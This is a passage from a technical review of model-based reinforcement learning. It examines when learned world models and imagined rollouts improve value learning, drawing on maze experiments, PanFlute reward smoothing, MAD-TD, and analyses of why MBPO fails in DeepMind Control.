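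Sun and colleagues also show how to remove the gap. They add reward functions that each check one entry of the final state, along with the corresponding value functions. A model-free algorithm can then recover the whole state from the values and find the secret in a fixed number of attempts.

A value function can therefore carry as much information as a model if it covers enough different rewards. Letcher and Fellows (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, prove that agents trained on a rich enough set of reward functions implicitly encode a unique and accurate world model. They extracted a model from an agent that had learned only to move a simulated arm to given positions. Policies trained entirely inside that model were close to optimal on goals that involved velocity. *General agents contain world models* (2025) reaches a related conclusion about agents that do well across many long-horizon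 goals. But these results give no such guarantee for an agent that learns from one sparse reward, as in the bit example.

### When the dynamics are simple and the values are not

Dong and colleagues make a different argument, which would hold even with unlimited data. In their main example, the state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary, and the reward is roughly its first digit. Each step drops that digit and shifts the rest one place to the left. The agent has two actions. The first only shifts the digits, while the second also changes the digit H places along, where H = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. The agent should use the second action whenever the digit about to move into that place is a 0, so that a 1 eventually reaches the front.

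For each action, a graph of the next state against the current one has at most three straight pieces, but the optimal policy has 2^(H+1) pieces because it depends on a digit far down the expansion. With a discount of 0.9, H is 10 and the policy has 2,048 pieces. The number of pieces needed to earn even 92% of the best possible return grows exponentially with H. The example is contrived, but when Dong and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments whose dynamics had at most four pieces, 8.6% had policies with more than 100 pieces.

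Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, give a discrete version. The state is a string of bits, each action flips two of them, and the agent earns a reward when all are 0. The next state is easy to predict. But flipping two different bits never changes whether the number of 1s is odd or even, so the agent can reach the reward only from strings with an even number of 1s. To compute the value, a network must determine whether that number is even, which logic circuits of a fixed depth can't do without becoming enormous. On simulated robots, Zhu and colleagues also found that networks consistently approximated the dynamics and rewards with lower error than they approximated the optimal Q-function.

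These results support searching with a model at decision time more than they support training on imagined rollouts. If a network can't represent the best values or policy, it can't learn them from rollouts. Dong and colleagues showed this in a random environment whose optimal policy had 765 pieces. DQN, a form of Q-learning with neural networks, fell short of the best return even with 16,384 hidden units and a million trajectories. So did SLBO and MBPO, which train their policies on rollouts from a learned model. When the agent instead searched three steps ahead with a learned model and used DQN's values to evaluate the states it reached, it came close to the best return.

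It is unclear how often this matters in practice. Dong and colleagues found no realistic environment in which a large enough network failed to represent the optimal Q-function. The dynamics can also be harder to learn than the value function, for example when much of the state is complicated but does not affect the reward.

### Several tasks with the same dynamics

A model of the dynamics remains useful when the reward changes, while a value function learned for one reward may be wrong for another. *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) analyses this advantage for a robot system that searches through imagined futures. It compares a planner with an imitation learner, which copies expert actions, on tasks that share dynamics but have different rewards.

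With K training episodes, the planner's shortfall from the best return shrinks in proportion to 1/√K on every task, however many tasks there are. The imitator must divide its demonstrations among the tasks, so in the worst case its average shortfall grows with the number of tasks until it reaches the maximum possible. With few tasks, however, imitation can be more efficient. The planner's guarantee is better only when the number of tasks exceeds roughly H⁴ × states × actions / ε, where H is the number of steps per episode and ε is the acceptable shortfall. For 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and a shortfall of 1, that is about 4 million tasks, ignoring constants and logarithms.

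The proof also depends little on predicting dynamics, since in its worst case the state never changes, whatever the agent does. Zhang and colleagues explain that the planner outperforms the imitator because it can score any new task. If it had to learn each task's reward separately, it would do no better. The theorem is therefore evidence that agents can reuse a model for new goals, but not that a model generalises better than a value function to unvisited states.

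### What the theorem leaves out

Theorem 1.1 addresses unvisited states more directly, but it makes the idealised assumption that the true transition function is among the candidates. If it isn't, the data may eliminate good approximations or leave no candidates at all. Young and colleagues point to a parallel in classification, where Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan found in 2001 that modelling the data as a whole tended to work better than predicting the label directly when there were few examples. With enough examples, direct prediction tended to do better, at least when the model of the data was wrong.

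The theorem also requires deterministic dynamics, so that one contradictory transition can eliminate a candidate. In a random environment, data can only make a candidate unlikely. Young and colleagues expect similar results to hold there, but did not prove them.

Training a neural network settles on one function that fits the data rather than eliminating candidates. Which function it settles on depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the order of the examples. Young and colleagues argue that learning a model places more constraints on the values, and so should make training more likely to find a function that generalises well. This is plausible but not guaranteed, since a network with no built-in factoring may fit every observed transition and still mispredict new combinations. Their maze experiments test whether an ordinary network learns the right structure.

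Finally, the theorem assumes that both methods start with the same prior knowledge. In practice, a designer may know more about the values than about the dynamics. A designer who already knew the true value function, for example, could only do worse by learning a model.

### Models that predict only values and rewards

If the advantage comes from predicting the whole next state, a model that predicts less may lose some of it. MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced in 2020, plans with a model that learns to predict only rewards, values and the policy, not future observations. Young and colleagues doubt that such models get the full benefit, because these targets constrain them less.

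In the bit example, all six transitions have a reward of 0, and the value targets are also 0 if they come from the false function. A model could then match every reward and value target while representing all six next states identically. Its representation would not record which bit had flipped, and that information is needed to find the reward.

Predicting less also has benefits, because a model that ignores details irrelevant to reward, such as a moving background, can devote its capacity to those that matter. The risk should also be smaller when an agent trains on many different rewards, since its values then contain more information about the state. Young and colleagues cite EfficientZero as evidence that additional training signals make MuZero more sample-efficient. This fits their argument, but faster learning could also come from refinement.

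## What happens when parts of a task are withheld from the agent?

Researchers can test whether imagined rollouts generalise by removing chosen transitions from an agent's data and seeing how it behaves where they are missing. Young and colleagues did this with the three-by-three mazes described earlier to test whether an ordinary neural network learns the kind of structure their theorem relies on.

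### Mazes with missing transitions

The goal is always the top left cell, and the agent receives a penalty of 1 for every step until it gets there. It can move in four directions or stand still. Its input shows its position, the goal's position, and which cells contain walls.

Every dataset contained all transitions from the eight possible one-wall mazes. The datasets differed in which transitions they included from the two-wall test mazes: all of them, only those on the path to the goal, only those from the cell furthest from the goal, or none.

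All three agents learned their values with DQN and differed only in where their training transitions came from. One agent replayed the dataset. The other two trained a model on the dataset and then trained DQN on the model's rollouts, which were one step long for one agent and ten steps long for the other. Each rollout started from a state in the dataset. The model was a plain feedforward network that predicted the reward, the chance that the episode would end, and the chance that each input feature would be on in the next state. Its design did not encode the rule that a move depends only on the agent's position and the cell it tries to enter.

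Each agent made a million updates with 320 transitions per update, so the ten-step agent used 32 rollouts each time. Young and colleagues ran every agent 30 times with different random seeds. They counted an agent as failing if, in any cell of a test maze, most of its runs preferred a wrong action. The results matched all their predictions:

| Data from the two-wall mazes | Replay | One-step rollouts | Ten-step rollouts |
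|---|---|---|---|
| Every transition | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Path to the goal only | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Furthest cell only | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| None | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The first row shows that DQN could represent and learn the right behaviour in these mazes, so the failures in the rows below it come from missing data.

In the second row, replay fails because its value function generalises wrongly. In one test maze, the agent has to move right from the bottom middle cell to reach the goal. The short routes from that cell go up through the centre or left through the corner, and a single wall can't block both, so moving right is never the best choice in a one-wall maze. In the test maze both short routes are blocked, so the agent has to take a five-step route instead of a three-step one. With the experiment's discount of 0.9, the five-step route is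 worth about −4.1 and an open three-step route about −2.7. Replay can learn the value of the five-step route from the data, but it has no transition for moving up in this maze. If DQN carries over a value close to −2.7 for that move from the one-wall mazes, the agent will walk into the wall.

A one-step rollout supplies the missing transition. DQN simulates moving up from the stored state, the model predicts that the agent stays where it is, and the update pulls the value of moving up towards −1 + 0.9 × −4.1, or about −4.7. Moving right, the correct action, then has the higher estimated value.

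The third row is the clearest evidence of generalisation. One-step rollouts only reproduce the data here, so the agent using them fails just as replay does. Ten-step rollouts continue into new cells. No route through a maze this small needs more than six steps, so these rollouts can reach the goal even with a few wasted moves. With ten-step rollouts, most runs chose the right action in every cell of the test mazes. Refinement can't explain this, because the agent had no stored transitions from most of those cells to refine. Young and colleagues also found that the model itself predicted the agent's position almost perfectly across all transitions in the test mazes.

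Every agent failed when it had no data from the test mazes. A better model would not have helped, because no rollout from a one-wall maze can lead to a two-wall one. The value function had to generalise without imagined data from the test mazes, and it did so badly. Imagined rollouts could extend the agent's competence from one cell to a whole maze, but only if they could start from at least one real state in that maze.

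Young and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid this problem. A second model could generate plausible starting states, although it might learn to produce only the states in its training data. Alternatively, the agent could plan at decision time, starting from the new maze it faces.

The mazes are tiny and their inputs explicitly encode where the walls are, so the rule for movement is easy to learn. The pass mark is also lenient, since an agent succeeds if just over half of its runs are right in each cell. But the experiment holds constant nearly everything that usually differs between agents with and without models, including the data, the value learner and the number of transitions per update.

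### Agents that collect their own data

Young and colleagues then studied agents that gather their own experience. They designed three environments where a model should be useful. Each has simple, factored dynamics and gives an agent that acts at random little reward to learn from.

ProcMaze generates a new maze for every episode, with a new start and goal. ButtonGrid is a five-by-five grid with buttons in random places. Stepping on a button switches it on or off, so the agent must reach every button without stepping on any of them twice. When all the buttons are on, the agent earns a reward, and the buttons switch off and move to new places.

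PanFlute has n pipes made of cells, and one action for each pipe. An action activates the bottom cell of its pipe, and the activation then climbs one cell per step and disappears after the top. The agent earns a reward of 1 only if the top cells of all the pipes are active at once. With pipes three, two and one cells long, it has to choose the longest first and the shortest last, so that the activations reach the top together. A random sequence of n actions has a 1 in nⁿ chance of earning the reward, which for nine pipes is about 1 in 387 million.

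An agent that never saw a reward could not learn to predict one, so all three environments occasionally jump to a rewarding state by themselves. In PanFlute with nine pipes, this happens about once in 81 steps. Young and colleagues defend this choice by noting that people gathered edible plants long before they worked out how to grow them. A replay agent can learn from these jumps that the rewarding state is good, but not how to reach it.

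The agents again used DQN with matched updates. For each update, the replay agent drew 320 stored transitions, and each model-based agent generated 32 ten-step rollouts from stored states. In the high-data condition, the agents took a million real steps with one update per step. In the low-data condition, they took 100,000 real steps with ten updates per step, so the total number of updates was the same.

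Young and colleagues tested three learned models, with a perfect model as a control. The simple model was the same plain network as in the small mazes. The other two followed the design of the Dreamer agents and made predictions in a compressed internal representation of the state. One used categorical variables, which take one of a fixed set of values, and the other used continuous Gaussian variables. The researchers tuned the learning rate and the amount of random exploration for each agent, environment and data condition on a medium-difficulty version, then kept those settings for the easier and harder versions.

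In ProcMaze and ButtonGrid, the comparison with replay came out as follows:

| Model | One million real steps | 100,000 real steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Clearly better than replay in the harder versions, but poor with one and three buttons | Further ahead of replay, and better than before with one and three buttons |
| Categorical | Clearly better than replay in the harder versions | Much worse than with more data |
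| Gaussian | Generally poor | No clear benefit |

Young and colleagues suspect that the categorical model needed more data because it can represent more complicated dynamics than these environments have. They attribute the simple model's trouble with few buttons to fewer examples of a button in any given cell and too little training on each example.

Refinement alone does not easily explain the advantage in the harder versions. Young's (2024) doctoral thesis on the same experiments, *Leveraging Generic Problem Structure for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, lists the sizes as three to five for the mazes, one to eight for the buttons and four to ten for the pipes. If a state consists of the agent's position and the location and setting of each button, ButtonGrid has roughly 1,250 states with one button, 5 million with four and nearly 7 billion with eight. Even a million real steps would cover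 only a tiny fraction of the largest version's states, so nearly every state the agent meets there is new to it. The replay agent also faces new states, and it coped worse as the number of buttons grew.

A difference in memory does not explain the gap either. The replay buffer held 100,000 transitions, so in the high-data condition the replay agent had lost nine tenths of its experience by the end. A model might have retained something from the discarded transitions. But in the low-data condition, the buffer could hold every transition, and the simple model's lead was still larger.

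These experiments are still weaker evidence than the small mazes. An agent that learns faster starts behaving well earlier, so it collects more useful data. Part of the simple model's lead may come from this difference in real experience, which could not arise when all the agents shared a fixed dataset. Young and colleagues also report only one score per agent, which doesn't separate visited from unvisited states.

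### Removing the structure, the long rollouts and the free rewards

OpenGrid, the open grid without factors described earlier, is a useful control. Young and colleagues tested it only with 100,000 real steps, the condition in which the simple model had done best elsewhere, yet the model fell further behind replay as the grid grew. If training on generated transitions were enough to explain the earlier gains, they should have appeared in OpenGrid too. Their absence suggests the model needs some structure it can carry over from one state to another.

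Young concludes that if a model can't fit the dynamics exactly, because of its design or insufficient training, a replay buffer with enough data eventually becomes more accurate and is then the better choice. Training on a mixture of real and imagined transitions might keep some of the benefits of both.

Young and colleagues also shortened the simple model's rollouts from ten steps to one, keeping the number of imagined transitions per update the same. In ProcMaze and PanFlute, ten-step rollouts were consistently much better. In ButtonGrid, they were generally better with little data, but one-step rollouts did better with few buttons and plenty of data. This is roughly what we would expect if longer rollouts help by reaching unvisited states, since the agent leaves few states unvisited after a million steps in a grid with few buttons. But the comparison can't rule out other explanations.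 Ten-step rollouts also train the value function more often on the states the agent's current policy leads to, some of which the agent may already have visited.

Removing the spontaneous rewards had very uneven effects but generally hurt the model-based agent. In ButtonGrid, the replay agent seemed to do better without them, perhaps because they had made its training signal noisier. In PanFlute, both kinds of agent did worse, and with a million real steps, replay outperformed the simple model. The model's advantage there depended on having examples of the reward to learn from. A model can help an agent reach a known reward in a new situation, but it is of little use if that reward is rare or absent in its training data.

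### When a learned model beats a perfect one

In some of the harder versions of PanFlute, agents with the simple and Gaussian models outscored the agent with the perfect model. Since their models' predictions were less accurate, the errors themselves must have helped.

Young and colleagues suspected that the models had smoothed the reward. In the real environment, activating eight of nine pipe ends earns the same reward as activating none, so an agent gets no sign that it is close. A model that predicts a small reward for eight ends, and a smaller one for six, lets the agent learn from partial progress.

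To check, they took models of the nine-pipe version after 10,000 steps of training and generated many test trajectories. The actions followed the rewarding order, which is alphabetical, 80% of the time and were random otherwise, so the number of active ends varied widely. The average predicted reward did rise with the number of active ends, although the true reward is zero unless all nine are active. The Gaussian model had smoothed the dynamics as well. When most of the ends were about to become active, it gave an appreciable probability to all of them becoming active.

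In a second test, Young and colleagues froze copies of the simple model at different points in its training, used each copy to train a value function from scratch, and measured how long each agent took to reach 95% of the highest possible reward rate. Agents learned fastest from models with an intermediate amount of training. With further training, the reward a model predicted for six active ends shrank towards its true value of zero, and agents learned more slowly from the model even though its predictions were more accurate.

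This effect differs from the generalisation discussed so far because the model's predictions about the states the agent has never visited are wrong. Training on them still improves the agent's behaviour, because in PanFlute getting more of the pipes right is a step towards getting all of them right. In an environment where near misses don't bring the agent closer to success, the same smoothing could mislead it. Without the perfect model as a control, the improvement would have seemed to come from accurate predictions.

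Smoothing might also have contributed in ButtonGrid, where the reward is all or nothing and a model could predict a partial reward when most of the buttons are on. Young and colleagues examined the effect only in PanFlute. ProcMaze gives the same penalty at every step, which leaves less room for a smoothed reward. The results in the small mazes are also supported by a direct check of the model's predictions.

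The effect may occur in larger systems. DreamerV2, an earlier version of DreamerV3, made progress in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with notoriously rare rewards, without any special exploration method. Young and colleagues note that its developers proposed smoothing as an explanation in 2021.

### Rollout length in Atari games

In an earlier experiment, Holland, Talvitie and Bowling (2018) found that rollouts need to move away from the agent's stored experience to be worth generating. *The Effect of Planning Shape on Dyna-style Planning in High-dimensional State Spaces* describes their tests in six Atari games, using DQN and at first a perfect model, which was a copy of the game's emulator. After each real step, the agent picked 100 of its 10,000 most recent states and simulated one transition from each. After 100,000 real frames, it had gathered about 10 million frames in all.

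This agent easily beat an ordinary DQN agent with the same real experience. But Holland and colleagues also trained a DQN agent that made as many updates as the planning agent, using only its own 100,000 frames. In every game except Seaquest, planning with the perfect model did little better than these extra updates alone, so most of the apparent gain from planning was refinement.

They then kept the number of simulated transitions fixed and varied the "planning shape", or how the agent divides these transitions between many short rollouts and a few long ones. It could make 100 rollouts of one step, 33 of three, ten of ten, two of 50, or one of 100. One-step rollouts did worst in every game. Longer ones clearly beat the agent with extra updates and approached the score of an agent that had played 10 million real frames. The pattern also held for a simpler learner, which estimated values as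 a weighted sum of hand-designed image features.

Since every agent in this comparison had the same perfect model and the same number of updates, the gain must come from which transitions the rollouts contained. Holland and colleagues conclude that a model has to generate unfamiliar experience to be useful. This is plausible, but they did not measure how unfamiliar the transitions were, and longer rollouts also follow the current policy for longer, which might also explain the gain. A perfect model also does not have to generalise, so the experiment shows how much good rollouts could help if a learned model could produce them, but not whether a learned model can.

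One-step rollouts did well in one of Young and colleagues' small mazes, where the data contained only a single path. An Atari agent explores partly at random, so its buffer probably already contains many nearby alternatives to its usual route, and a single imagined step adds less.

Holland and colleagues then used learned models, which predicted the next image from the last four images and the action. With a model trained in advance on recordings of skilled play, they saw evidence of an advantage over extra updates in every game except Space Invaders, where the model had trouble predicting bullets. Rollouts of intermediate length usually worked best. In Asterix, for example, ten rollouts of ten steps beat both shorter and longer ones, presumably because errors build up over a long rollout. The comparison with extra updates favours the model, however, because the recordings gave it information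 that the agent with extra updates never received.

In the fairer test, the agent learned its model from its own experience during play. Scores were generally lower, but it still consistently beat the agent given extra updates in Asterix, Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man. Holland and colleagues describe the benefit as modest. They tested each agent in the game it had trained on, so the scores again combine performance in visited and unvisited states.

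In Seaquest, the model trained on skilled play sometimes did better than the perfect model. Holland and colleagues wondered whether the trained model had overfitted to the recordings in a way that happened to help. Young and colleagues suggest smoothing as another possible explanation, but nobody has tested either explanation for this game.

### Related results since 2025

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have directly replicated the experiments in the withheld-layout mazes or the three online environments. Newer work supports some of the findings, though with different agents and tasks.

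Longer rollouts have also helped in robotics, where *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) trained robot policies partly on imagined experience and found that longer rollouts gave better policies throughout the range it tested. Its explanation differs from that of Holland and colleagues. The robot gets a reward only when it completes the task, and a longer rollout is more likely to get from an early starting point to a success. On this account, longer rollouts help by connecting more starting states to the reward, whether or not the states in between are new.

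*Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) reports gains on unseen game levels for agents trained entirely on imagined rollouts. However, it compares complete systems and does not test the effect of withholding chosen transitions from otherwise identical agents.

Every agent without a starting state from the test maze failed, and Zhao's experiments had a similar result. Agents trained on one set of environments and were tested on different ones with the same underlying dynamics. Those that searched with their model at decision time did better in the test environments than Dyna agents, as one would expect if Dyna's rollouts seldom start near those environments. The two kinds of agent also use their models differently in other ways, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from the starting states.

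## Do imagined transitions help with untried actions in familiar states?

In one of the small mazes, one-step rollouts corrected the replay agent's mistake by supplying the outcome of an action missing from its data. Untried actions in visited states are also very common outside such mazes, because an agent that replays old experience while its policy changes may encounter them in almost every update.

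### How a critic comes to depend on untried actions

In robot control, an action is usually a set of continuous numbers, such as the force at each joint, so the agent can't compare every possible action. Many agents therefore train two networks, an actor that chooses the action and a critic that estimates its value. For a stored transition from s to s′, the critic's target is

r + γQ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action the current actor would choose in s′. The reward and s′ come from the replay buffer, but a′ does not. If the actor has changed since the agent was last in s′, the buffer may contain nothing that shows what a′ does there.

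Suppose the agent once took the action 0.1 in s′, and the critic has learned that action's value correctly. The actor now selects 0.7, which the critic values at 9 but is really worth about 4. With a discount of 0.99 and no reward, every replayed transition into s′ gets a target of about 8.9 instead of about 4. Replay can't correct the 9 directly, because no stored transition starts with 0.7 in s′. Training the actor can worsen the problem, because it moves the actor towards the actions the critic values most, including those it overvalues. The agent could discover the error by returning to s′ and trying 0.7, or a world model could predict the outcome. If the model predicted no reward and a next state worth 4, the update would pull the 9 down towards 4.

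Errors of this kind can also make learning diverge, as Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024), in *MAD-TD*, show for linear value functions. Van Hasselt and colleagues had proved that replay is stable when the policy is fixed, because the agent also updates the states it uses as targets. For action values, the same balance has to hold for state-action pairs, and a change of policy upsets it. Let Dᵢ record how often an earlier policy i produced each state-action pair, P the probabilities of the next states, and Πᵢ and Π the action probabilities of policy i and of the current policy. Learning is stable if the matrix on the left is positive definite (the matrix counterpart of A being positive in the earlier two-state example):

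Σ Dᵢ(I − γPΠ) = Σ Dᵢ(I − γPΠᵢ) + γ Σ DᵢP(Πᵢ − Π)

The sums run over all the policies that filled the buffer. The term with I − γPΠᵢ is always positive definite. The term with Πᵢ − Π is zero if the policy has never changed, but otherwise it can be large enough to destroy stability. Good features may still prevent divergence by generalising values correctly from tried actions to untried ones, so how much this matters in practice is an empirical question.

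### Testing the critic where only the action is new

Voelcker and colleagues trained TD3, an actor-critic algorithm that learns from replayed experience, to make a simulated dog walk. The dog is one of the hardest bodies to control in DeepMind Control, a widely used suite of simulated tasks. During training, they set aside 5% of the agent's transitions and measured the critic's error on them, the usual check for overfitting. They then reset the simulator to each set-aside state, took the action the current actor would choose there, and measured the critic's error on the true outcome.

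Both measurements use the same states, so any difference between them comes from the action. Most of these states are familiar to the agent, since they also appear in the training data as the end of the preceding transition.

The critic's error was higher on the set-aside transitions than on the training data, and highest on the current actor's actions. Ordinary overfitting would explain the increase on the set-aside transitions but not the further increase on new actions. The agent in these measurements made one update per real step. When Voelcker and colleagues raised this to 8 and then 16, the critic's overestimates grew, even though the agent already had two standard protections, a regularised network and a pair of critics from which it used only the lower estimate. This may be why Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) got worse with 20 updates per step in the earlier work that Lu and colleagues cite.

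The test measures how far the critic's estimate is from a bootstrapped target, so it can show that the estimate is inconsistent with the environment but not the exact error in the value. It also requires a simulator that can be reset to any state, and a physical robot can't be reset this way.

### A small dose of imagined data

MAD-TD, the method Voelcker and colleagues propose, replaces 5% of each training batch (about 26 of 512 transitions) with imagined transitions. To generate each one, the agent takes a stored state, selects an action with the current actor, and uses the world model to predict the reward and next state. Every rollout is one step long. The agent updates its actor and critic eight times for each real step.

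When the simulator test was repeated with imagined data in the batches, the critic's error on the current actor's actions fell to about the level of its ordinary validation error, and the early overestimates disappeared. This is more than refinement, because the simulator test showed that the critic had improved on actions whose outcomes it had never observed, although only in familiar states.

Imagined data also improved scores on the dog tasks, which were each run with ten random seeds. Without it, the agent's scores stagnated or fell as the number of updates per step rose. With 5% imagined data, they rose or held steady on every task. Apart from making the dog run, few tasks gained much from the additional updates themselves. The main findings also held for a simulated humanoid. Some other methods periodically reinitialise their networks to allow many updates per step, but this barely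 helped MAD-TD.

The agent without imagined data is an unusually good control. It still trains its world model, because learning to predict the next state also gives the actor and critic a better internal representation of the current one. Voelcker and colleagues also turned off decision-time planning in these runs. Because imagined transitions replace real ones, the agents' updates are matched, and they differ only in whether the critic learns from transitions the model predicts.

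Three other experiments narrow down the cause:

- When the imagined transitions used random actions instead of the current actor's, scores on the dog and humanoid tasks fell almost to the level of the agent without imagined data. Random actions are just as untried, so novelty alone isn't enough. The action has to be one that the critic's targets depend on.
- Scores fell steadily as the model's networks shrank. With 64 units per layer instead of 512, some benefit remained, and with even smaller networks the agent did worse than without imagined data. The accuracy of the predictions therefore matters.
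- SynthER, which generates whole transitions similar to those in the buffer, failed on most of these tasks and beat a random policy only at making the humanoid stand and walk. Its generated actions resemble those of past policies, which may be why it didn't help. This comparison is looser than the others, because SynthER ran with its own code and networks.

Raising the share of imagined data above 5% did not significantly improve scores, and very large shares lowered them, presumably because the agent had begun to exploit the model's errors.

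Voelcker and colleagues give two reasons why a model might handle untried actions better than a critic. First, training constantly pushes the actor towards actions that the critic overvalues, while the model's errors do not depend on this process. Second, critics tend to diverge early in training, when a slightly wrong estimate that stabilises is more useful than one that keeps growing. The first reason holds only while the model's influence is small. Training mainly on imagined transitions would push the actor to exploit the model's errors as much as the critic's, which is consistent with the poor results when the share of imagined transitions is large.

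The method can't correct every mismatch between old data and a new policy, because its imagined transitions start only from states that past policies visited, and the current policy may reach others. It also learned slowly on some robot-arm tasks with sparse rewards, where the hard part is finding the reward.

### MBPO and its success in OpenAI Gym

MAD-TD had a well-known predecessor that relies on imagined data much more heavily. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, introduced Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), which adds imagined rollouts to SAC. It works as follows:

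1. The agent trains an ensemble of seven neural networks on its real transitions. Each network predicts a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over the next state and reward.
2. The agent takes a real step with its current policy and stores the transition.
3. It draws stored states at random and starts a k-step rollout from each, using the current policy's actions. It generates 400 of these rollouts for every real step, and a randomly chosen network makes each prediction.
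4. It puts the imagined transitions in a separate buffer and makes 20 to 40 SAC updates on them.

The agent repeats steps 2 to 4 and retrains the ensemble at regular intervals. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) explains that using actions from the current policy shifts the training data from what old policies did towards what the current one would do.

Janner and colleagues tested MBPO on simulated robots similar to those in OpenAI Gym. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it did as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. They also ran SAC on Hopper, a one-legged robot, with about as many updates as MBPO but no imagined data. This sped up learning only marginally, so extra updates on replayed real data do not explain MBPO's lead on Hopper.

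Janner and colleagues got MBPO's best results on Hopper with rollouts that grew from 1 to 15 steps during training, but one-step rollouts gave much of the same benefit. Since one-step rollouts start from stored states, much of MBPO's gain on Hopper seems to have come from untried actions in familiar states. MAD-TD tested this idea directly five years later.

### Similar robots, opposite results

Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) found the first sign that this success might not carry over. In *Can we hop in general?*, they ran several algorithms on the Gym and DeepMind Control tasks for a single robot, Hopper, with 30 seeds each. MBPO did at least as well as SAC in Gym but earned no reward in DeepMind Control.

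The two Hoppers look alike and have the same goal, but the DeepMind Control version has an extra joint and a reward between 0 and 1. Its episodes also continue after the robot falls, whereas a fall ends the episode in Gym. The set of familiar states may therefore differ, since an agent that often falls will fill its buffer with states in which it lies on the ground and receives no reward. To test whether the difference in how episodes end explained the failure, the researchers removed the early ending from the Gym version. MBPO then performed poorly, but SAC scored about the same as before, and so did ALM, another algorithm that uses imagined rollouts and had also failed in DeepMind Control. The way episodes end therefore explains only part of the failure.

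Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, showed that the problem went far beyond Hopper. They compared MBPO with SAC on six Gym tasks and 15 DeepMind Control tasks, using six seeds for each and the same settings. They limited rollouts to one step so that errors could not build up. In Gym, MBPO consistently outperformed SAC. In DeepMind Control, it never improved on its initial random policy in six of the 15 tasks, including some with the humanoid and a four-legged robot. In the other nine, it learned more slowly than SAC or at the same pace. The paper's settings list 20 updates per real step for both algorithms, but elsewhere it describes SAC as making one, so the two may not have had the same number of updates.

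ALM also made no progress on the six tasks where MBPO had failed. *Simplifying Model-based RL* (2022) introduced ALM, which compresses each observation, predicts the next compressed state, and trains the compression, the model and the policy with a single objective. It explores differently from MBPO and uses imagined rollouts to train the policy but not the critic. When Barkley and Fridovich-Keil trained the policy on real transitions instead, ALM performed well.

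Some agents of this kind succeed in DeepMind Control. DreamerV3 does very well there, and MAD-TD succeeded on the humanoid tasks with one-step rollouts from stored states, an approach MBPO also attempted. Whether imagined transitions appear to help therefore depends on both the algorithm and the benchmark suite, and a result from one suite is weak evidence about the other.

### A bad model and a perfect one

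The failures might seem to show that a learned model can't predict the results of untried actions in these tasks. But Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found that the model's predictions were poor even for actions the agent had already taken. They expressed the error as a percentage:

100 × ‖ŷ − y‖ / ‖y‖

Here y is the vector containing the true next state and reward, ŷ is the prediction, and the bars denote the length of a vector. They measured the error on the replay buffer, which is also the model's training data. The error settled well below 25% in all six Gym tasks. In the six tasks where MBPO failed, it settled above 25%, and in the two Hopper tasks among them it was above 100%. A model that always predicted zero would score exactly 100%. The models had therefore failed to learn the transitions in their own training data, so their failures are weak evidence of how well a properly trained model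 would generalise.

Tuning the network size, learning rate and training schedule across 441 runs produced no consistent improvement. On two of the failing tasks, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil also varied the share of imagined data in each batch, normally 95%. Scores fell as the share rose, and in the task of making the humanoid stand, even a very small share lowered them severely.

They then gave MBPO a perfect model by resetting the simulator to stored states and simulating the current policy's actions from there. MBPO made progress in tasks where it had previously learned nothing, but in four of the six tasks they tried, it still did not consistently learn faster than SAC.

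This is the strongest evidence against the value of imagined transitions, because every imagined outcome was correct. But the result may reflect how MBPO uses them. Because 95% of each batch is imagined, most targets depend on next states that the agent never updates from. Van Hasselt and colleagues had warned that this imbalance can destabilise learning even with a perfect model. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil did not test this explanation. They found that periodically reinitialising the actor and critic helped MBPO in some tasks, though SAC did even better with the same treatment.

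### Two defects in the model's training

In a follow-up, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) traced much of the failure to two details of how MBPO trains its model. An agent that learns nothing also collects poor data, so they first had to separate the model's problems from the agent's. They trained SAC to make the humanoid stand, saved its experience, and fed that experience to MBPO's model gradually, as if the agent were collecting it.

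Even with good data, the model predicted rewards close to zero when the real ones were much higher. MBPO trains each network to predict the state and the reward as one list of numbers, without adjusting for their different scales. Under a simple squared error, for example, an error of 5 in a joint's speed adds 25 to the loss, while predicting 0 for a reward of 0.5 adds only 0.25. Training therefore does little to correct the reward predictions. Since imagined transitions make up most of each batch, the critic learns to assign low values to everything, which gives the policy no useful signal for improving.

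Rescaling every target to a similar range almost eliminated the error in the predicted rewards. The agent now made progress on the standing task, but it still did worse than SAC.

The other defect is that MBPO's model, like many world models, predicts the change from the current state to the next. This often works well because most quantities change little in a single step, but the networks' predictions were much more uncertain for the humanoid than for a walking robot from Gym. When Barkley and Fridovich-Keil had the networks predict the next state itself, the uncertainty dropped sharply.

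They then tested the two changes separately and together on the failing tasks, of which the follow-up counts seven instead of six:

| What the model predicts | Original scales | Rescaled targets |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the state | Close to random | Some improvement, but low scores |
| Next state itself | Close to random | Strong scores in five of the seven tasks |

With both changes, MBPO beat SAC in those five tasks, three with a humanoid and two with a four-legged robot. It also kept its good results in Gym.

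Filtering out uncertain predictions did not work without the repair. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested two descendants of MBPO on the humanoid's standing task. M2AC keeps the half of its imagined transitions on which the ensemble agrees most and lowers their rewards according to the remaining disagreement. MACURA, the method from *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, rejects any transition whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Both methods failed with the original model and recovered with the repaired one. One likely reason is that disagreement can't reveal an error that every network in the ensemble shares, such as predicting a reward near zero.

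MBPO still failed on the two Hopper tasks after the repair. Hopper's state includes a contact sensor, whose reading jumps when the foot touches the ground. A Gaussian prediction has a single peak, so it can't represent a reading that is likely to be either zero or large. Without the sensor, the repaired MBPO matched SAC at making Hopper stand, but not at making it hop.

### Reading a failure correctly

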